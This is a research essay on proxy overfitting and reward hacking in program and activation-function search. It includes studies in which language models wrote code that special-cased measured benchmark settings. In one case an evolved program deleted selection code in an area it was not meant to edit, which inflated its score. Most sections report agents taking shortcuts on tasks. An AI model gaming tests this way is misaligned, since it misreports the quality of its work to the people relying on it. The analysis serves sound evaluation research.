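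Mixed batches cause a different problem. If half the examples come from (0, 0.5) and half from (0.5, 1), the batch covers (0, 1), and its mean of 0.5 is not typical of either half. The output for 0.6 is then 0.44, instead of the 0.37 it would be in an unmixed test batch.

Sorted data can distort the function's output even in large batches. Suppose the examples arrive in order of size and one batch runs from 0.55 to 0.65. The function keeps the whole ripple at 0.6 but only 22% of it at 0.65. The order of the examples alone has given a difference of 0.05 a large effect that it never had in training.

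With photographs, a single mean over the tensor gives little information about any one image. In an image network, the tensor holds many *channels*, each responding to a particular pattern at every position in the image. Batch normalisation computes separate statistics for each channel, whereas Turbulent pools all channels, positions and images into one mean and one standard deviation.

In a large, shuffled batch, these two numbers barely change from one batch to the next, so Turbulent is nearly a fixed pointwise curve. Unless the batches were small, its poor result on ImageNet probably came more from the shape of that curve than from its dependence on other examples.

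### Batch normalisation and its two modes

In training, batch normalisation replaces each value x of a feature with

γ · (x − μ_B)/σ_B + β,

where μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of that feature across the batch, and γ and β are trainable numbers. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and it allows faster and more stable training. During training it is plainly batch-dependent.

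*Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) explains that a network with batch normalisation keeps running averages of the batch means and variances during training, and normalises with those averages once training is over. Its output for an example then depends on that example alone. Using the running averages during training as well makes training blow up, because the weight updates and the normalisation counteract each other.

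The printed code for Turbulent has no such second mode. It recomputes m and s from each tensor it receives, so a network trained on batches of 128 would apply a different function when given one example at a time.

Switching modes can itself increase error, because the later layers have adapted to values computed with batch statistics. Wu and Johnson trained a 50-layer ImageNet network that normalised over only two images at a time. It did poorly on new images when it used stored averages, and its error was about 6.5 percentage points lower when it used statistics from random pairs of test images.

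### Recomputing the statistics on test data

If a trained network's stored averages no longer fit the data, researchers can recompute them on a batch of unlabelled test examples. Two groups tried this on image networks in 2020.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) explains why recomputing the normalisation statistics on corrupted images should work. Noise or fog in a photograph changes the mean and spread of the values inside a network, but the later layers were trained on values with a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the corruption changes nothing else, normalising with the new mean and variance removes its effect. Turbulent's z uses the same arithmetic.

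They tested the idea on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet's test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. A standard ResNet-50 rose from 39.2% accuracy to 50.7%. If they discarded the stored statistics entirely, they needed about eight images to do better than the unadapted network, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32. They also tried a weighted average of old and new,

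μ = (N · μ_train + n · μ_test)/(N + n),

where n is the number of test images and N sets how much the training statistics count. With N = 16, even a single test image helped.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found that about 100 examples gave most of the benefit. They also tried computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reusing them for every later batch of that corruption. Performance fell only slightly, so the benefit came mostly from information about the corruption rather than about the particular images in each batch.

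The same papers also report cases where recomputing the statistics doesn't help or lowers accuracy. Nado and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original test set, with no corruption to correct. Schneider and colleagues found that the gains vanished for large networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. In Wu and Johnson's experiments, a network misclassified 23.4% of clean ImageNet photographs with its usual averages, but 39.7% with averages from photographs with altered contrast. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, concluded that the method helps substantially with only a narrow set of shifts and makes some cases worse.

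Researchers now call this family of methods *test-time adaptation*, and recent results fit the older ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, recomputed the statistics of an image network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, under 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points on average, and from 27.1% to 63.7% in the hardest condition, severe impulse noise. It fell slightly in seven conditions with mild changes, such as in brightness or fog, where the network was already at least 90% accurate and had almost nothing to correct.

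They also varied the batch size on six of the corruptions. The unadapted network averaged 68.5%. Recomputing the statistics raised that to 82.3% with batches of 32, 83.4% with 128 and 83.6% with 512. Batches of 32 were therefore enough for most of the improvement, but each batch in this experiment contained a single corruption at a single severity, with the classes in no particular order.

Real data often arrive with several corruptions at once, in very small batches, or with an uneven mix of classes. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, identified batch normalisation as a main reason adaptation becomes unstable in all these settings. Networks whose normalisation does not use the batch were more stable, although many of them also failed by assigning every image to the same class.

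Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, explain why a larger batch does not help when images arrive sorted by class. During a long run of one class, the batch mean describes that class, so a network that subtracts it removes some of the information it needs to recognise the class. A larger batch from the same run only gives a more precise estimate of that one class's mean. Their method uses no batch statistics. With images arriving one at a time, it had the highest mean accuracy in all sixteen settings they tried, eight of which had images sorted by class.

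Other researchers still use the batch but try to correct its problems. *BP-TTA* (2026) rebuilds each incoming batch so that every class has the same number of examples, using the network's predictions as labels and filling gaps from a memory of earlier images. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) separates a mixed batch into groups and normalises each group on its own. *CAMA* (2026), which adapts models that combine images and language, applies a correction for small batches. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the correction raised accuracy by 0.5% with 16 images per batch and by 7.0% with four. Without it, results with four images per batch also varied about twenty times as much between runs.

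Some applications supply suitable data. In *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026), a network recognises hand gestures from muscle signals, which differ between recording sessions. Blending in statistics from the current session restored accuracy to about 69% once the researchers had at least seven repetitions of the gestures, enough to represent the session. All the signals in a session come from the same person and sensors, so the whole batch shares the same shift.

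### Leaks between examples

Networks can also use batch statistics to solve a training task without learning what the task was meant to teach. The best-known case comes from *contrastive learning*, which trains image networks without labels. The researcher takes two random crops of each image and trains the network to match one with the other among many crops from other images. The matching is meant to teach the network features useful for other tasks.

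*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called MoCo. It divided each batch of 256 images among eight processors, and each processor computed batch statistics for its own 32 images. Both crops of an image were therefore normalised with statistics from the same 32 images, while the wrong answers came from earlier batches with other statistics. A network could identify the right answer from traces of its own group's statistics, whatever the picture showed.

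To prevent this, He and colleagues shuffled the second crops among the processors before normalisation and restored their order afterwards, so that the two crops of an image got their statistics from different groups. Without shuffling, accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, while the features soon became worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. They had at first described a leak between examples only as a possible cause, but the comparison makes that explanation convincing, because shuffling changes only which images share statistics.

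Ioffe deliberately produced a leak in ordinary classification. An ImageNet network trained on random batches of 32 reached 78.3% accuracy. Ioffe then built every training batch from 16 labels with two images each, and a network trained this way reached only 67% on individual images. Its accuracy was 76.5% when the test batches also contained two images per label and the network normalised with their statistics. The network had learned to classify images that come with a partner. When Ioffe put the two partners in separate halves of the batch and normalised each half separately, accuracy on individual images recovered to 77.4%.

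Wu and Johnson found a similar effect in an object detector, a network that proposes several hundred regions in an image and then classifies each one. With one image per processor during training, all the regions in a batch came from the same picture. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100, was 30.7 when it used stored averages to normalise test images. The score rose to 41.7 when they shuffled regions between processors during training, which removed the leak, and to 41.5 when they left the leak in place but normalised each test image with the statistics of its own regions.

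That detector did almost as well as the repaired one even though it still used information from other examples. Unlike in the case of Ioffe's pairs, those examples are always available, because they are regions of the same image. Wu and Johnson therefore call this use of batch statistics legitimate, but they consider it often illegitimate in ordinary classification, because the network no longer makes an independent prediction for each example.

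### Is batch use exploitation?

The case against Turbulent can be set out in five steps:

1. Turbulent's output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch.
2. Every OOD test batch in the lab comes entirely from the shifted range, so its statistics carry information about the shift.
3. Turbulent's low lab error depends on that information.
4. The settings in which people would use the function do not supply it.
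5. An advantage that depends on information missing from the target setting does not transfer, so it is proxy overfitting.

Anyone can confirm from the code that the output depends on the batch, and the batch contains information about the shift because of how the researchers split the inputs. It is still a conjecture that the low lab error depends on this information. The formula makes it plausible, but only an experiment with stored statistics could settle the question.

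Defenders of batch use would argue that real settings do provide this information. Nado and colleagues point out that large systems already process predictions in batches for efficiency, often from streams of thousands of examples per second. Schneider and colleagues give the examples of a car driving through a sandstorm and a factory camera gathering dust. In such cases many consecutive examples share the same shift, which can be measured without labels. A function that reads the shift from its batch is then adapting to its surroundings, and the lab's unmixed test batches are a fair test of how it would perform in use.

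This reply justifies the function for a particular deployment, but not for the goal of Vitvitskyi and colleagues, who wanted functions that would work in other networks and on other tasks. ImageNet, for example, normally has no shift that a function could detect from the batch.

The results on CLRS-30 fit the defence less well. The test inputs there are all longer than the training inputs, so a test batch shares a common shift, yet Turbulent came last. Perhaps a longer list changes the values inside a network in a way that subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation cannot correct. If so, using the batch helps only when it contains information about the shift and that information means the same thing as it did during the search.

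### A criterion

Independence between examples, which Wu and Johnson emphasise, is a safe rule but too strict as a general test. It would rule out recomputing statistics for the car in the sandstorm, where the method has a sound basis and large measured gains. The cases suggest asking instead whether the information a function takes from its batch is also available, with the same meaning, in the target setting.

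"Available" means that whoever uses the network will have a large enough batch and can put it together without already knowing the answers. "The same meaning" means that the statistic relates to the correct answer in the same way as it did when the search or training came to rely on it.

| Case | What the batch supplies | Available in use? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector that normalises over one image's regions | What the regions of that image have in common | Yes, with every image | Yes |
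| Statistics recomputed during a lasting corruption | How the corruption changes internal values | Yes, after a few dozen images | Yes |
| The same method on images sorted by class | The average of the current class | Yes | No, the class average replaces the effect of the corruption |
| Training batches with two images per label | The fact that another image has the same label | No, since pairing requires the labels | Not applicable |
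| MoCo without shuffling | Which group of images a crop belongs to | No, since the matching task ends with training | Not applicable |
| Turbulent on a drifting sensor, in unmixed batches | The current range of the readings | Yes | Possibly, if the drift resembles the lab's shift |
| Turbulent as a general-purpose activation function | Whatever the batch happens to contain | Not reliably | Not reliably |

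Whether a function can legitimately use its batch depends on the function's intended use, so the same code can be legitimate in one deployment and an exploit in another. Before the search, researchers therefore have to decide whether the winning function will be applied to single examples or to batches, and where any batches will come from. Vitvitskyi and colleagues never specified this, and AlphaEvolve had only the lab's batches to guide its search.

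Batch use can pass the test and still be a bad idea. On ImageNet-v2, a batch would have been easy to collect and its statistics meant the same as in training, but they were noisier than the stored averages, and accuracy fell. Batch use also creates a problem that accuracy does not measure, because the same photograph can get a different label depending on which other photographs arrive with it. Ioffe regarded this as undesirable in itself, and it would make errors harder to reproduce.

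The experiments in which Nado and colleagues reused the first batch suggest a check. A developer can measure m and s once, on a sample from the target setting, and keep them fixed. If the function still has its advantage, it needed only a description of its environment, and the developer can ship it with those constants and no batch dependence. If it loses the advantage, the advantage depended on the particular examples that shared a batch, and the developer should find out what information those examples revealed.

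## Overfitting told apart from cheating, leakage and harmless failure to transfer

A candidate that scores well in a search and poorly elsewhere may have overfitted the proxy, but there are other possible causes. The program may detect the test, or a fault in the scorer may have let it score without doing its task. The improvement may also be real, but the second test may have no headroom to show it. The remedies differ, so whoever runs the search needs to know which cause applies.

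### Four explanations for a gap

A candidate can fit the statistics of the test data without any code that identifies the test. It then works well because the data happen to have a certain range, spread or shape. Turbulent, the activation function that uses the mean and standard deviation of its batch, may have gained part of its lab advantage this way.

A candidate can also contain a *fingerprint*, a feature that detects the test setting and makes the program behave differently there. In the simplest form, the code checks whether the problem size is one the scorer uses, and runs a fast routine if it is and a slow one if it isn't.

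If the scorer is faulty, a candidate can score highly without doing the task even on the examples used for scoring.

Finally, a real gain can fail to appear on other problems. For example, a program that is faster on one problem will be no faster on another where the old program already reached the limit of the hardware.

Fitting the statistics and fingerprinting are both forms of proxy overfitting, because the candidate really does perform better on the measured cases but has no advantage on others. Two more measurements are usually enough to distinguish between the explanations.

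| Explanation | New settings, same scorer | Original settings, corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the statistics of the data | The advantage shrinks | The advantage stays |
| Fingerprint | The advantage shrinks, unless the program recognises the new settings too | The advantage stays |
| Fault in the scorer | The advantage usually stays | The advantage disappears |
| Real gain without room to show | No advantage, but the old program is already near the limit | The advantage stays |

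### A search for faster GPU programs

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) classifies failures of this kind in searches for faster GPU programs. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, worked on 22 tasks. Twelve were cryptographic, and the other ten were scientific computations, such as simulating fluids or magnets, from the benchmark introduced in *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026).

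The loop was simpler than AlphaEvolve's, because it kept only one current best program and no population. In each round the model received the task description, the current best program and detailed timings, and wrote a new version. The evaluator ran that version on three settings, such as three problem sizes, and computed

S = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3),

where each f is the program's speed on one setting, as a fraction of the highest speed the chip could reach. Any wrong answer reduced S to zero. The new version replaced the current best only if S rose. Most searches ran for ten to fifteen rounds.

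For each task, Gallego held back a further setting, such as another problem size or a different kind of input, and ran the winning program on it once, after the search. This is a *held-out gate*, a test of the search's winner on settings never scored during the search. The task descriptions required the models to write programs that worked for any parameter values, and no prompt encouraged them to game the score.

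Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the starting program, or *seed*, on the visible settings. Of these 53 programs, 37 (70%) were also at least 5% faster on the held-out setting and gave correct answers there. The other 16 failed, six from Opus, six from GPT-5.5 and four from Gemini. Another language model, following written rules, then graded the suspect programs by how they worked, and Gallego reviewed the grades. The speeds below are multiples of the seed's speed.

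| Grade | What the program does | Wins | Example | Speed in the search | Speed held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs fast on the measured case and neglects the rest | 9 | A step in a proof protocol | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| B | Gives wrong answers on a path that the search never ran | 2 | A check on table lookups | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
| C | Has a branch for a held-out setting that the task description disclosed | 4, all counted as transfers | A hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 |
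| D | Uses a method tuned to the statistics of the data | 3 | Adding points into bins | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign | Makes a real gain that the held-out setting has no room to show | 2 | A transform used in cryptography | 1.40 | 1.01 |

### Fast paths for the measured case

The proof-protocol program multiplies values from d tables, and d was 2 in every visible setting. Opus added a branch for d = 2 with a hand-arranged sequence of three multiplications, and left all other values to an untuned general loop. The held-out setting had d = 3, so the program used the slower general loop there. In its explanation, Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case". The task description forbade fixing such values at compile time. The winning program complied because it read d at run time and then branched on it.

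Whether this branch does any harm depends on what the program is meant to do. Suppose a user's seed program spends equal time on d = 2 and on the held-out case. The new program runs the first part 8.14 times as fast and the second 0.90 times as fast, so the whole job takes about 62% as long as before. The job would become slower only if the held-out case took up almost 90% of the original time. Gallego asked for programs that handle all parameter values well, and by that standard the gain did not transfer, but a user who only needs d = 2 still has a program that is about eight times as fast.

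In six of the nine grade-A cases, the held-out speed was between 0.88 and 0.95 times the seed's, so the main loss was the speedup seen in the search. Two cases were much worse. In one, the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, GPT-5.5 wrote special routines for sizes 32, 64 and 128 and left a crude method for all other sizes. Gallego estimates that at the held-out size of 256, the crude method does about 32 times as much arithmetic as the seed. The program was 2.95 times as fast as the seed in the search but ran at 0.23 times the seed's speed at size 256.

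The other severe case contains no branch. Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use small lookup tables. Each thread of the program uses the routine three times in the visible setting but fifteen times in the held-out setting, where the tables no longer fit in the chip's fastest storage. The rewritten program ran at 2.10 times the seed's speed in the search but at 0.34 times its speed in the held-out setting. Gallego grades this A because the program's behaviour depends on the setting in which it runs. It could just as well be a D, since the code does not check which setting it is running in and is just suited to the conditions under which the evaluator measured it.

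### Errors on a path that never ran

In the lookup task, the visible settings all used one number system and the held-out setting used another. Gemini wrote code for both, but in its code for the second, a constant of about nine billion was off by five. That code never ran during the search, so the error did not affect the score, and the program won with a speed of 36.5. GPT-5.5's program had the right constant and ran at a speed of 46.0 in the search and 27.2 in the held-out setting.

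Gemini's error was an ordinary bug that selection could not detect. It was not really a case of overfitting, because it did not raise the score.

In the other grade-B program, by contrast, the same specialisation caused both the gain and the failure. The program draws random samples from a probability distribution whose dimension varies. Opus prepared special versions for dimensions 8, 16 and 32, the three that the evaluator measured, and used the version for 32 for all other dimensions. At the held-out dimension of 24, the spread of the samples was about ten standard deviations from the correct value.

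The activation function Symmetric Phase-Flipped may have had a similar problem, if its jumps between two curves hardly ever occurred in the lab.

### Tests disclosed in advance

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake. For the hash function, the description named the variant that the gate would use, and Gemini wrote a separate fast path for that variant, so the program passed easily. Such a pass is little evidence of how the program performs in other settings, because the program was written for the gate's setting too. Machine learning researchers call this fault *leakage*.

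A separate branch for each known case does not in itself prevent transfer. On a task that applies a hash repeatedly, Opus sent both disclosed input widths through one well-tuned routine, and its speed was 17.3 in the search and 17.5 in the held-out test. Gallego counts this as genuine transfer. Transfer suffers when the program is tuned only for the expected cases.

To find out whether disclosure caused the branches, Gallego repeated the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed. Four of the nine winners had a dedicated branch for the held-out setting when it was disclosed, and all four branches disappeared when it was removed. One new branch appeared in a different search, which GPT-5.5 added for an input width used in a public standard. GPT-5.5 also tuned the other widths in that search, and the gain transferred. The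 disappearance of the four branches is fairly convincing evidence that disclosure caused them, especially as some depended on arbitrary constants that a model would be unlikely to guess.

The experiment gives much weaker evidence that disclosure inflated the held-out results. Seven of nine winners passed the gate with disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it. Gallego emphasises one pair, in which GPT-5.5's held-out speed on a transform for lattice cryptography fell from 2.31 with disclosure to 0.68 without. But on the same task, Gemini rose from 0.54 to 2.17 without disclosure, and Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29, although neither had written a branch for the held-out setting in either condition. In the original searches, with the same disclosed description, Opus had reached 2.21 and Gemini 3.96. Results on this task clearly vary a lot between runs, so with one run per condition,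 chance could also explain GPT-5.5's fall.

### Methods tuned to the shape of the data

The bin task adds each of several thousand points to one of many bins. During the search, the points were spread evenly over the bins, but in the held-out data about 38% of them went into a single bin.

Gemini's program gave each bin to one of the GPU's parallel lanes, which added that bin's points one at a time. With evenly spread points, each lane had about one point to add, and all the lanes finished together. With the skewed data, one lane had many points to add while the others waited, and the speed fell from 6.87 times the seed's to 1.02 times. Opus's program also relied on the points being evenly spread. It set aside a list sized for the expected number of points and used a slow method whenever the list overflowed, so its speed fell from 8.36 times the seed's to 1.18 times. Opus's result was just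 high enough to count as a transfer and Gemini's was not, although the two programs had nearly the same weakness.

Grade D is the most similar to the overfitting in the AlphaEvolve search for activation functions. Some of the printed functions have curves that suit the lab's narrow range of inputs, much as Gemini's program suits evenly spread points, but none contains a check for whether it is running in the lab.

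Unlike Gemini's program, Turbulent measures the statistics of its data while running. A function could use those statistics as a fingerprint to tell the lab's training batches from its test batches and switch to another formula. Turbulent uses them only to shift and rescale the region where its ripple is large, so "fitting the statistics" describes it better than "fingerprinting".

### Real gains with no room to show

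Gemini's faster version of the cryptographic transform gained most at small sizes, where arithmetic limits the speed. At the much larger held-out size, speed depends on how fast the chip can move data from memory. The seed had already reached that limit, so no program could have shown a significant gain there. Opus had a similar result on a simulation of sound waves, with a speedup of 1.26 in the search and 1.00 on a held-out grid, where the seed and the winner both ran at 97% of the chip's limit.

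The same thing may happen in tests of activation functions. ReLU, GELU and GELU-Sinc performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10. That could mean GELU-Sinc's advantage in the lab did not carry over to images, or that this network and dataset leave little room for any activation function to improve the results. Measuring the best accuracy any function can reach in the network would help decide between these explanations.

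### What the 30% includes

The failure rate includes the two benign cases and leaves out the four programs that passed because of a disclosure. If the two are removed and the four added, 18 of 53 wins (34%) had a bug, a fingerprint or a fit to the data's statistics, and 33 (62%) transferred without a dedicated branch for a disclosed test. Some of these 33 transferred almost perfectly. For a computation with points on elliptic curves, Opus wrote a program that read all the details of the curve while running, and its speed was 2.70 in the search and 2.71 on a different curve. Others kept only part of the gain, such as Opus's program for the lookup task, which fell from 44.0 to 4.80.

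Selecting on the visible score therefore found many real improvements, but the size of the visible gain often predicted the held-out gain poorly.

The percentages are rough. With only 53 wins, sampling error alone would allow a true failure rate from about 20% to 44%, and the wins are not independent, because they share tasks and models. All the results come from one type of chip, with one search for each combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. The hash-chain program came out almost the same. On the proof protocol, Opus again produced a winner that ran at 0.89 of the seed's speed on the held-out test, but this time the program neglected the arithmetic for the held-out number system and had no branch for d = 2. The repeated binary multiplication search found no improvement. The general pattern may well be stable, but the grade of any single program depends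 partly on luck.

The choice of held-out setting also matters. In the sampling task, GPT-5.5 wrote special versions for dimensions 8, 16, 24 and 32 and a general version for all others. The held-out dimension was 24, so the gate tested a special version, and the program passed with a speed of 18.6. A held-out dimension of 20 would have tested the general version.

### Faults in the scorer

In all of Gallego's cases, the evaluator measured the visible settings correctly. For example, the proof-protocol program really was about eight times faster at d = 2. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which the score was wrong.

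A language model processing a long text stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. The cache can grow very large, so engineers look for rules that discard the less important tokens but still let the model answer questions correctly. The researchers used a language model to evolve such rules and scored each rule by a second model's answers with the reduced cache.

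Two of the searches produced rules that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. The rules were supposed to discard 88% of the tokens but kept all of them. The original code ordered the tokens by importance and returned the last k, where k was the budget. An edit had deleted the few characters that made this selection, so the function returned the entire list, and the scorer never checked its length. When the researchers restored the missing characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best rule from their other searches scored 84.6.

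The search had scored candidates on only a small part of the question set, but the 95.6 came from the full set. The false advantage carried over fully to the new questions because the same fault affected them. Both rules would have passed a held-out check that used new data but kept the old scorer.

In a later, longer search, a rule that respected the budget scored 90.7, but almost 200 rounds later a program with the same deletion scored 95.6 and also replaced it as the best. Comments in the file marked the deleted characters as part of a section the model should not edit, but the system did not enforce them. Poudel and colleagues treat such reward hacking as a sign that the evaluator lacks a check. Their evaluator now rejects any rule whose output has the wrong length.

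AlphaEvolve users report similar problems. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as "a frequent failure pattern" but give no rate. One user found that a program had defined a new kind of list with a different meaning of length. A program can cheat in this way without changing the evaluation function, by returning an object that the function evaluates incorrectly. Another user said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Before a run, a separate language model checks the set-up for known loopholes. The mathematicians found this useful, but new exploits still appeared during the runs.

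Overfitting differs from a loophole in how it can be repaired, even if every case of overfitting is also counted as a fault in the scorer. One check on the length of the output completely closes the loophole in the cache search. Gallego's evaluator measured three settings when the task called for a program that handles all of them. Adding a fourth setting would only give the models a fourth case to tune, and no finite list of settings would cover every case.

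### Does reward hacking require intent?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. The definition does not mention intent. If held-out speed is the true objective, the proof-protocol program shows that Gallego's proxy is hackable, because the proxy score rose to 8.14 while held-out speed fell to 0.90. Gemini's bin program does not show this, since its held-out speed stayed slightly above the seed's.

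Other recent work also does not appeal to intent. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards, argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation pressure can produce reward hacking in otherwise well-behaved models. Gallego claims that selection pressure alone produces the gaming, and gives theorems on how far it can inflate a score.

The cache search supports this view best. Deleting a few characters could easily be a slip, and the program would have spread anyway because it scored highest. Gallego's slow multiplication routine is also good evidence, because Opus never mentioned the held-out case in ten rounds of explanations.

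The fast paths are harder to classify. Opus wrote of "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified one branch by saying that the benchmark's sizes were already known. Writing a fast path for a common case is normal programming practice, and these remarks do not show an intention to deceive, but they do suggest that the models aimed their proposals at the measured settings before selection had any effect. Selection then kept the fast paths. Gallego could have separated the models' influence from that of selection by hiding the measured settings from the models while still selecting on them, but did not run that comparison.

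Requiring awareness would also make the term hard to apply. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks for AI agents, and two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. In 59.3% of these, the agent identified the specific shortcut in its text or questioned whether the method was valid. Most of the remaining runs contained only general remarks about overfitting or generalisation. A definition that required explicit awareness would depend on what agents write down, and would exclude about two-fifths of the runs even though the agents took the same kinds of shortcut.

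The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking*, on the forum LessWrong, recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a faulty reward during training. People also use the term for *task gaming*, in which a model takes a shortcut on a task described in a prompt. The essay separates the two because a model can game tasks even if no faulty reward ever taught it to, and because the two problems need different remedies.

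Evolutionary search does not fit this division neatly. In Gallego's loop the language model is frozen, so the score never trains it, and it can at most game the task within a prompt. The programs, however, improve over many rounds of selection by the score, much as a model does in training. A series of programs can therefore come to exploit a faulty score even if the model that wrote them never games the task.

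The nearest equivalent of the essay's proposal for program search is to keep "reward hacking" for exploits of the scorer, but current usage is broader. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) applies "hack" both to programs that exploit the scoring function and to programs that store the expected answers. A program with stored answers gives correct outputs on the tested inputs, so it is an extreme kind of fingerprint. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It distinguishes systems that game a training signal from those that break the intended limits of their environment, but describes its categories as somewhat overlapping.

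The narrow usage is more helpful for diagnosis because it helps the searcher find the right repair. A searcher who hears that a program hacked its reward will naturally look for a loophole in the evaluator. The search for activation functions shows no sign of one. Turbulent did have a low error on the lab's test points, and more careful scoring would have produced the same number.

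## Why selection raises the score without raising quality

A correctly computed score can still overstate how good a candidate is. The candidate may have been lucky with the particular test examples, or it may be better at the kind of problem used in the proxy but no better at the target. Selection favours both kinds of candidate because the score does not distinguish luck or proxy-specific skill from quality.

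### Two parts of the gap

Let Ŝ be a candidate's score on the test sample that the search used, P its average score over all the samples that the proxy's generator could produce, and T its performance on the target. All three have to be on a common scale, such as improvement over a baseline. Then

Ŝ − T = (Ŝ − P) + (P − T).

The difference Ŝ − P is luck. It averages zero for a candidate chosen without regard to its score, but not for one selected because it scored highest. The difference P − T is *proxy-only skill*, which helps on the proxy's data but not on the target's. Both are forms of proxy overfitting. On average, rescoring the candidate on a fresh sample from the same generator removes the luck but leaves the proxy-only skill unchanged.

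### The winner's bias

Suppose that n candidates are equally good, and that each score equals their common true value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The noise can come from the choice of test examples or from a network's random starting weights. Each score is right on average, but the highest one is too high. If M is the largest of the n noise terms and E means "average", then for any positive number λ,

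e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ n · e^(λ²s²/2).

The left inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upward. The right one replaces the largest term by the sum of all n terms, each of which averages e^(λ²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[M] ≤ (ln n)/λ + λs²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n).

This limit is 3.03s for 100 candidates and 3.96s for 2,500. If the noise terms are independent, the actual averages are about 2.5s and 3.5s.

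If a test has 400 yes-or-no questions and every candidate is 80% accurate, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 · 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. The best of 100 candidates will score about 85%, and the best of 2,500 about 87%, although none is better than 80%. This gap between the best score and true accuracy grows very slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks faster with the size of the test. With 40,000 questions, it would be ten times smaller.

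Real candidates differ in quality, so selection favours both good candidates and lucky ones. If true quality and scoring noise are both Gaussian, with standard deviations q and s, then on average a fraction q²/(q² + s²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this fraction in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real.

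Hu and Tang also ran a pre-registered study that reused the same test items in every round. The final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. Some of these loops also made large real gains. But when Hu and Tang started a newer model from an instruction that was already good and selected on 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points over the first four runs on each of two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

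### Repeated use of one test set

The calculation for the winner's bias assumes that nobody uses one candidate's score to design the next. An evolutionary search does use scores this way, so the bias can grow much faster than the calculation predicts.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on a machine learning competition with n hidden yes-or-no labels. A competitor submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score above one half, and then submits the majority vote of the kept lists. The vote combines their small advantages over chance, so its score exceeds one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n), but on new data it does no better than a coin toss. Picking the best of the k random lists would gain only about √((ln k)/n).

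The study of such problems, called *adaptive data analysis*, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) followed with a practical method called the reusable holdout. An analyst submits a result found on the training data, and an algorithm compares it with the same measurement on the held-out data. If the two agree closely, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the held-out value with random noise added.

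Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Both methods work by limiting how much the analyst learns about the test data. Dwork and colleagues use a counting argument to show why this helps. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers, and so at most 2ᵏ ways for the analysis to continue.

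### Gallego's upper bound

Gallego, whose searches for GPU programs produced many winners that failed on a held-out setting, applies the same argument to program search. The model has N test settings drawn at random, scores that lie in a range of width B, and a total of k bits of feedback over the whole search. With probability at least 1 − β, no program that the search scored has a true average more than r below its measured score, where

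r = B · √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

The proof counts the programs that the feedback could lead to. If the language model's random choices are fixed in advance, the opening program is settled, and the next depends only on the opening program's feedback. With one bit of feedback per round, there are two possible programs in round two, four in round three, and so on. That makes at most 2^(k+1) programs, including the first, and one could in principle list them all before drawing any test settings.

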